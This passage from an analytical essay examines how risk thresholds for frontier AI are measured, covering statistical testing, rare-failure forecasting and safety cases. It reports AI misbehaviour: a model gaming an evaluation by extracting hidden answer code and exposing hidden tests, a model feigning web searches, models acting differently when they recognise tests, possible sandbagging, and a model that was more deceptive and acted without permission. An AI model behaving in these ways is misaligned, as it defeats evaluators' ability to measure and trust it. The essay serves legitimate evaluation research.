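
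Defenders of measured rates can point out that language models are much easier to test than aircraft computers. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They also allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to reach the one-in-a-billion level. A popular chatbot receives inputs far too often to qualify, but serious attempts to build a weapon with one might be rare enough if only a few hundred people a year make them. A developer could simulate far more attempts than will ever happen, provided the simulated attempts resemble the real ones.

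According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Three in ten and six in ten

Many tests of dangerous abilities have too few trials to support even a modest claim. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder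 later reported that a later saved version of the model had done so in 6 of 10.

The observed success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but the underlying rate may not have doubled. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. If the underlying rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper end. The interval for 6 successes in 10 is about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from about 26% to 65%.

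Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. If they were equally capable, the nine successes in twenty attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these counts are only weak evidence that it is. With about 40 attempts each, the testers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

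How much this matters depends on the threshold. If a developer had promised extra safeguards once the success rate passed 50%, neither result would settle whether the model had passed it. If the threshold were the ability to complete such an attack at all, one success would have been enough. Ten failures in ten trials would have been much less informative, because the 95% upper limit on the success rate would still be 26%. A small test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but is poor evidence that a model lacks it. If the burden of proof lies with those who say that a model is dangerous, developers have an incentive to run few trials.

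AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. This average reflects partial progress, which the count of finished attacks leaves out. A model that always stops at step 30 is closer to succeeding than one that always stops at step 3, but both would score 0 out of 10 for finished attacks.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A measure of how close a model came to failing can also be used to estimate failures that have not yet happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, presents a method for doing this. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that it refuses once may work on the thousandth try. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Even when no query in a test set produces the behaviour,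 a few can have noticeably higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and the method uses these to estimate how fast the danger grows as more people ask.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores

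log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst query in a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to the point where S = 1/n.

They tested this by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For four Claude models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

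The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is larger than these proportions suggest. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with freely sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

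Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across a whole deployment, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A developer that looked only for queries that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

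The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt to the model. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while real deployments receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

A later test, reported by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, making each look safer than it was. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the behaviour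 was mild, so the result does not show that forecasts about chemical weapons and frontier models would fail in the same way.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. The tail may bend away from the straight line, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, no forecaster who sees only ordinary prompts can predict the rare scores. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn,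 however, that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

Other researchers try to produce the rare events deliberately, then correct their estimates to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a form of importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Eshra and colleagues work in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the most extreme results and search near them for worse ones. They then multiply the proportions kept at each stage to estimate the overall probability. If each stage keeps a tenth, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

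These methods avoid the zero-failure bound, which applies only to testers who sample blindly and record only success or failure. They can also be combined with forecasting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that direct estimates of elicitation probabilities could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. All these methods still require someone to decide which prompts the probability covers.

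### Choosing what to count

A model's probability of failure depends on the inputs it is given, as Eshra and colleagues make explicit. They built their prompts from random numbers by a fixed rule, so that anyone could reproduce the distribution, and found that the estimates varied substantially when they changed the distribution. They warn against treating the results as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model fail, finds serious failures. But the search determines which prompts appear, so the share that succeed is not the probability of failure in any independently chosen population of prompts.

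The choice of which conversations to count can greatly change a reported rate. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is a malicious request, and the model complies with 1% of those. The failure rate is correctly reported as one in a million over all conversations, or 1 in 100 over malicious requests. A developer that reported the first rate could lower it by attracting more harmless users, without preventing any harmful answers. Malicious requests are the more useful class for a misuse threshold, but the developer has the fewest reliable examples of them.

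For ordinary misbehaviour, drawing the sample from real traffic works well. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real traffic. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half and a comparison was possible. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts was correct in 7.

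The team's worst prediction concerned what it calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model through OpenAI's interface, and conversations with attached files. The team expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic. That is good enough for minor misbehaviour, but a serious kind could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies without being detected.

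Developers often change models, safeguards and instructions, so a model may not stay the same long enough for its record to show how often it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. In their view, testing alone can give confidence in a repair only if the changed program runs for a long time without a failure. In the OpenAI study, the frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

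A developer might reply that all its earlier models were safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that argument too. If all n earlier products met their requirement, and the observer began with no view about the success rate, the probability that the next one will meet its requirement is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, there is still a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth is not safe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful when it is built to do what they could not.

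Attackers are harder to deal with than change, because they respond to the safeguards. If a safeguard fails independently on 1 request in 20, an attacker who keeps repeating a request has a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 59. A skilled attacker does better, because he can learn from each refusal what to try next. The tester then has no fixed p to estimate. Defenders can instead count whole attacks, for example by measuring the share of expert teams that break a safeguard within a week. That share is a proper frequency with a sensible reference class, but each trial takes a team a week, and ten failed attacks would leave an upper limit of 26%, as on the cyber range.

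A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from evaluations. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, and about 5% of those from real use. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but the team found that GPT-5.2's reasoning about being tested more often seemed to affect its decisions in tests of whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If so, repeating such a test a million times would give a precise estimate only of how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. The team's simulated conversations largely avoid this problem, since the model took only about 5% of them for evaluations. But they do so by copying ordinary use, which makes them less useful for studying catastrophic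 requests, since ordinary users hardly ever make them.

### From a successful test to a real harm

If the threshold concerns harm, even a perfect estimate of a test result is not an estimate of how often that harm would occur. On the cyber range, the testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it access to the network, as AISI explained in a passage quoted by Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. To get from 3 successes in 10 to a yearly rate of serious attacks, someone has to estimate how many people would give such instructions, how they would get the model to comply, how real networks differ from the simulated one, and how much damage would follow.

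Defenders of the frequency reading can accept this and claim less. A developer could give rates only for the steps of its risk model that it can test repeatedly, such as refusals and completed attacks, and state the rest as assumptions. This seems to be the best version of the frequency reading for frontier AI. Outsiders could check part of the argument for themselves, although the final claim about the chance of catastrophe would not be a measured frequency.

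### A judgement inside a measurement

An evaluation by METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, suggests that even the repeatable steps need judgement. It measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

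Under METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
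| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval around 11.3 hours does not include either of the other estimates. It covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and attempts, but not the choice of scoring rule. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without cheating might prefer to count cheating as failure. One who fears that the model will pursue its goals by any available means has some reason to count it as success, though a trick that works on a badly built test may not work elsewhere.

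The usual defence is to choose the rule in advance and also publish the results under the alternatives. METR already had a standard rule and reported all three figures, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters, which they could not have seen from a verdict alone. But METR did not accept the result from its own rule, and it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still reached a conclusion about OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it did not believe that the model met the threshold. That may well be right, but another evaluator could repeat every run, confirm all three time horizons, and still not know whether to agree.

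## Reading thresholds as recorded expert judgements

To decide whether to agree with METR about GPT-5.6 Sol, the second evaluator would need to know which scores METR relied on, how far it trusted the trend, and what might have changed its mind. If thresholds are read as expert judgements, these reasons matter more than any single figure. Outsiders should check a developer's verdict on a threshold much as they would check a medical diagnosis or an auditor's opinion.

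### When there is nothing to count

There is no series of past catastrophes caused by frontier models from which to calculate a frequency. An analyst can use a reference class instead, such as terrorist attacks since 1970 or earlier models from the same developer, but she has to judge which class is similar enough. If she publishes only the resulting rate, readers cannot see that judgement, which may matter more than anything in the count. It is more honest to state who reached the conclusion, on what evidence and with what doubts.

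A judgement can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI went from "we cannot rule out" to "we now believe" in 25 days because it had gathered more evidence and become more confident. Astra need not have become any more capable in that time.

Even a threshold on a measured quantity needs some judgement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers base shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI still expects that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

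The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis argued in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990) that a probability in a safety assessment is a degree of belief. Assessments of nuclear plants and waste repositories deal with events so rare that records alone cannot supply the probabilities. He held that treating probabilities as degrees of belief lets analysts combine expert opinion with experiments and operating records.

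On this view, counts are still evidence. An analyst who thinks a pump is unreliable has to revise that belief if she sees it start 500 times without a fault. But she also has to judge whether the pump on the test bench resembles the one in the plant.

Safety engineers recorded such judgements long before Apostolakis wrote. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's Ministry of Defence later asked for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulations of 1994 required British railway operators to have an accepted safety case before they ran trains. In this tradition, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its system meets it. The argument may well include measured failure rates, but the operator must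 explain why they are the right ones to use and why they are low enough.

### A safety case, step by step

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a trustworthy fact. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence.

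*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case meant to show that a model lacks the ability to help criminals attack computer networks. The case uses a template by Goemans and colleagues, and its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer must first say how much risk is unacceptable, as Buhl and colleagues do in their example.

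This claim has two parts. The first is that the model would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer has to connect each part to something it can test. For conventional attacks, it might argue that a model unable to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, even with good tools, would be of little use against a real network.

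If the evidence is that the model completed none of 40 simulated attacks, the formula for tests with no successes gives a 95% upper limit of about 7% on its success rate.

Inferring the claim from that figure requires several assumptions. The simulated network must be no harder to attack than a typical real one, and the testers must have drawn out the model's abilities about as well as criminals would. Another assumption is that nobody retrains the model to be better at hacking. The developer cannot prevent such retraining if thieves steal the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

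A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim or the evidence for it. She might discover that the testers stopped every attempt after an hour, although a criminal could leave the model running for a week. The developer can repeat the test with longer runs, narrow the claim or withdraw it. If she suspects that the model failed on purpose, the developer will find it harder to reply, because longer runs would not settle that. The objection and the answer should stay in the document so that the next reviewer does not have to start again.

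Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the template itself. The template supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument linking the two. A reader therefore can't tell why a model's failure at the attacks the testers thought of should be evidence that it would also fail at attacks nobody has thought of.

An inability argument no longer holds once the model acquires the ability. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues thought such arguments might be adequate for the models of the time. OpenAI cannot use one for Astra in cybersecurity, because it believes Astra has the relevant ability. It must instead argue either that safeguards will stop the model from causing harm it could otherwise cause (a *control argument*) or that the model would not cause harm even though it could (a *trustworthiness argument*). Both require more judgement about how people and models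 will behave.

### What outsiders need in order to check a judgement

A critic needs a published record that contains at least:

- the names or roles of the people who reached the conclusion, and of anyone who could overrule them. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject what the Safety Advisory Group recommends, so "OpenAI concluded" could refer to either;
- the date of the evidence and the exact version of the model;
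- the alternatives that the assessors considered and why they rejected them, including other ways of scoring the same test;
- any dissent, preferably in the dissenter's own words;
- the findings that would make the assessors reopen the question, written down before anyone knows whether they will occur.

Dissenting opinions and conditions for reopening the decision seem to be the parts of the record most useful to a critic and easiest for a developer to leave out. If five of six reviewers thought a model safe, the sixth reviewer's reason is a good place to start looking for a defeater. Without conditions for reopening, a developer can explain away each new piece of bad news separately and never return to the original decision.

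Published work on safety cases often falls short of this. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many did not specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence had to be. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release. These are mostly academic papers, so companies' internal practice may differ.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

Some developers have begun to keep fuller records. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI adopted safety cases for its own training and deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards). The company called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour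 of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

The guidelines formally provide for dissent. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a report on them with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

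On paper, this covers much of what a critic would want, but the people who can check it are mostly inside the company. 卜 reports that the safety cases go to internal oversight bodies and that auditors get enough access to verify them, whereas OpenAI promises to share the findings of its investigations into serious incidents with the public.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, which leaves open how often either happens.

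Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, in work that it describes as complementing its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one, Apollo Research, which will send a team of six for four months. Apollo will test four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

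1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims would fit naturally into a safety case, and a single well-documented attempt during internal use would refute the third. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers should at least learn where evidence is missing.

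Written dissent also depends on staff feeling free to dissent. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI talked about the dismissals, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

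Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who are unsure which conversations with outside experts the company allows could become more cautious. Someone whose job is to attack a colleague's safety case needs to be more certain than most about what is allowed.

### How confident a safety case can make its readers

The claim in a safety case can include a probability, and readers can separately have more or less confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny, and her record shows that such predictions are right about 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasts are, which is separate from what she forecasts, even if the forecast includes a probability.

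A developer can make a weaker claim so that it can support the claim better. Claiming that a model poses no cyber risk at all is hard to support with much confidence. It is easier to support a claim that the chance of damage above a given amount is at most a given percentage. A reader comparing two safety cases therefore needs to know both how much each developer claims and how well it supports the claim.

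Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety-case specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Bloomfield and Rushby regard confidence as a degree of belief in the top claim, which makes a probability the natural way to express it, but they do not judge a case by that number alone. Reviewers first ask whether the evidence is weighty enough and the logic sound. They then look for defeaters and check how the developer answered them. Finally, they consider the remaining doubts and whether someone has consciously accepted each one and recorded why.

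The arithmetic of combining claims is discouraging. Suppose that a safety case needs eight claims to be true and that its assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all eight are true is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

Often nobody knows whether they are independent. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be larger than the eight separate 5% doubts added together, which come to 40%. Without knowing how the claims depend on each other, the assessors can therefore be sure only that

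0.60 ≤ P(all eight true) ≤ 0.95

The lower limit applies if the claims never fail together, and the upper limit if they always do. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the assessors would need about 99.4% confidence in each claim. In similar calculations for a seven-component fragment of the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues found that each component needed about 99.3% confidence. They expect such confidence to be very hard to reach when a component involves a judgement about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

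Barrett and colleagues describe the 66% confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. The remaining 34% is not the chance of disaster, because even if one of the eight claims is false and the argument fails, the model may still be harmless for some other reason.

A small doubt can still account for most of the estimated risk. If the assessors are 95% confident in a case, and the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, the 5% doubt alone contributes 1 in 20,000 to the overall risk. That is 500 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example.

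A developer can strengthen its case by adding a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 66% chance of holding, there is an 89% chance that at least one holds. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this structure might help. But two arguments, like two safeguards, may fail together, for example if both rely on the same testers.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA gave a more basic reason for caution in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence. Proponents had mostly supported their methods with an example in which the result looked plausible, and had seldom run experiments or compared the results with history. When Graydon and Holloway changed details of such examples, they got clearly implausible results. They wanted the methods properly validated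 before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Barrett and colleagues are more hopeful, but they also found it challenging to put numbers on confidence. One of their proposals is to have language models supply the probabilities in place of experts, which would let outsiders reproduce the figures but wouldn't show that they are accurate. They still think that trying to quantify confidence improves a safety case, because it shows which doubts matter most and therefore which defeaters to work on first. This seems a sensible use for the numbers, since an assessor can be roughly right that one claim is much shakier than the others even if "95%" is no better than a guess. A rule that permits release at 95% would depend on that guess being good.

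### A risk score of 0.18

A number in a safety case can also be too vague to be right or wrong. To illustrate statistical reasoning, Lee and colleagues describe a system whose owner has set a risk threshold of 0.25. The owner estimates the system's risk score at 0.18 from testing and field data, and accepts the system for deployment because this is below the threshold.

The meaning of 0.18 is unclear here. It could be a frequency, such as the share of tasks that go wrong, in which case a reader would want to know which tasks and how wrong. It could be someone's belief that a harmful event has an 18% chance of happening over some period, which would be alarmingly high for a serious harm. Or it could be a unitless index that averages the scores for several hazards. A system that scored 0.9 for security and 0 for four other hazards would then average 0.18 and pass.

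The example is deliberately simple, and Lee and colleagues themselves list underspecified criteria for what is acceptable among the main shortcomings they found in the 112 studies. They want developers to state their thresholds and standards of evidence explicitly.

Their case study does better, because its figures are open to more specific objections than 0.18 is. An AI model replaced one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts, and the researchers tested the arrangement on 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments and human–AI pairs in 2.8%, below a limit of 5%. A reader can point out that the difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than one bid in 200, and that two reviewers can agree on a wrong score.

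### The Nimrod and the trouble with arguing for safety

The most serious criticism of safety cases comes from the inquiry into an aircraft accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only a few years old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the Nimrod's case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they ended up documenting what they already believed.

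The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing view. People whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases answer that the document should include that attempt. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the developer whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and OpenAI's dissent reports have a similar purpose. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that this adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved the work without examining it properly. An adviser who only checks that a document exists adds very little, so OpenAI's rule that the training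 team must respond is useful because a response requires an actual objection.

Measured rates have this problem too, since a team that wants its model to be safe can choose an easy test. But a team can fix the pass mark for a test in advance, and an argument has no equivalent. Writing down the conditions for reopening a judgement is probably the closest substitute.

Feakins and colleagues call a document that rubber-stamps a system "paper safety", and they fear that frontier AI could be heading that way. Their main complaint is that much of the work on AI concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start designing and maintain it until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument that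 they are safe. AI developers usually justify adopting safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but they lose that justification if they drop the practices that made safety cases work there.

The criticism is largely fair, though OpenAI's guidelines partly address it because they apply before and during training. The comparison with engines is limited because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, whereas engineers specify what an engine should do before they build it. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than the equivalent record is about an engine, and the argument has to rely more on late tests.

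The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence about risks throughout development. Haddon-Cave had suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" so that their authors would keep the dangers in mind. Some AI researchers have proposed reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

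### Whether anyone can be that confident

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that developers' safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. If that is right, careful records will not help much, because nobody is in a position to make the judgements being recorded.

One kind of argument in Lee and colleagues' catalogue illustrates this worry. A developer argues that its system is acceptable because it follows the developer's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk. An auditor can check the first premise, but the second covers every model the framework will ever apply to, including models with abilities its authors did not foresee. It is difficult to see what evidence could justify high confidence in the second premise.

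thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a related doubt about OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks that they would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them, but that even then they would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks and safeguards. A list can be complete as far as its authors know and still omit the failure that happens.

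The best reply to MIRI is that the people who write a record need not claim more confidence than they have. They can write that they do not know, and if the burden of proof lies with the developer, it must then hold the model back. This answers MIRI in principle, but in practice it depends on developers accepting that answer when a delay is expensive. A company that needed 99.4% confidence in each of eight claims about an unfamiliar model might have to stop very often, and its staff would be under pressure to overstate their confidence.

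In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The company can evidently reach an unwelcome conclusion and act on it. But according to thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI thus also had a commercial reason to drop the model, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if customers wanted a model whose safety case had a serious flaw.

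## Reading thresholds as judgements about unknown rates

On the mixed reading, assessors can quantify doubt about their own judgement by publishing a range of possible rates, with their confidence in each part of the range. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors in roughly this way since the 1970s, and a few research groups have begun to do the same for AI.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

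Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a *triplet* with its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. They disliked the common practice of multiplying likelihood by damage and calling the product the risk. An accident that kills one person every year and one that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years both average one death a year, but a regulator might well want to treat them differently.

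If nobody knows how often a scenario occurs, its triplet contains a curve instead of a single figure:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, xᵢ is its damage, and pᵢ(φᵢ) spreads the assessors' confidence over its possible frequencies.

Some regulators set different limits for different amounts of damage. The Dutch nuclear regulator, an example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for accidents with 10 × N deaths, which is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. California's SB 53 has a single cut-off of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it does not distinguish an attack that kills 60 people from one that kills a million.

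### When a test should change a belief about a rate

An unknown rate is easier to imagine for turbines, which trip repeatedly, than for the misuse of a model that a company releases once. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that an assessor need not start by assuming that such a rate exists. She only has to judge that the trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that she considers every order of the same results equally probable. For example, if two of twenty trials are failures, she thinks they are as likely to be the 3rd and 11th as the last two.

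If she would say the same of any number of trials, her probability for a particular sequence with k failures in n trials must have the form

∫ φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ

This is the probability she would give if she believed that the trials had a fixed but unknown failure rate φ, and p(φ) described how her confidence was spread over its possible values. Her judgement about order therefore commits her to reasoning as if there were an unknown rate, and she can use Bayes' theorem to revise p(φ) after each result.

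Exchangeability also shows when test results should not change her mind. Results from before and after a developer repairs a safeguard are not exchangeable, because it matters whether a failure happened before or after the repair. Most importantly for a threshold, the tests have to be exchangeable with real attempts at misuse. They are not if she thinks that real attackers will try harder than the testers did, or that the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

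Suppose she is 80% confident that the tests resemble real attacks. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the tests reveal nothing about real attacks, in which case she would expect 1 real attack in 100 to succeed. Clean tests are equally likely in both cases, so they leave the 20% unchanged. However many there are, her probability that the next real attack succeeds cannot fall below

0.2 × 1/100 = 1 in 500

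Only evidence about the resemblance itself, such as a comparison with attacks that have actually happened, can bring it lower.

### Modest confidence and clean tests

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even when the tests are exchangeable with real use, an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate needs about 10,000 failure-free trials before her probability of a failure on the next one falls to 1 in 10,000. She would need fewer if she already had some reason to think the rate was low, but hardly anyone could honestly draw the whole curve p(φ) before testing.

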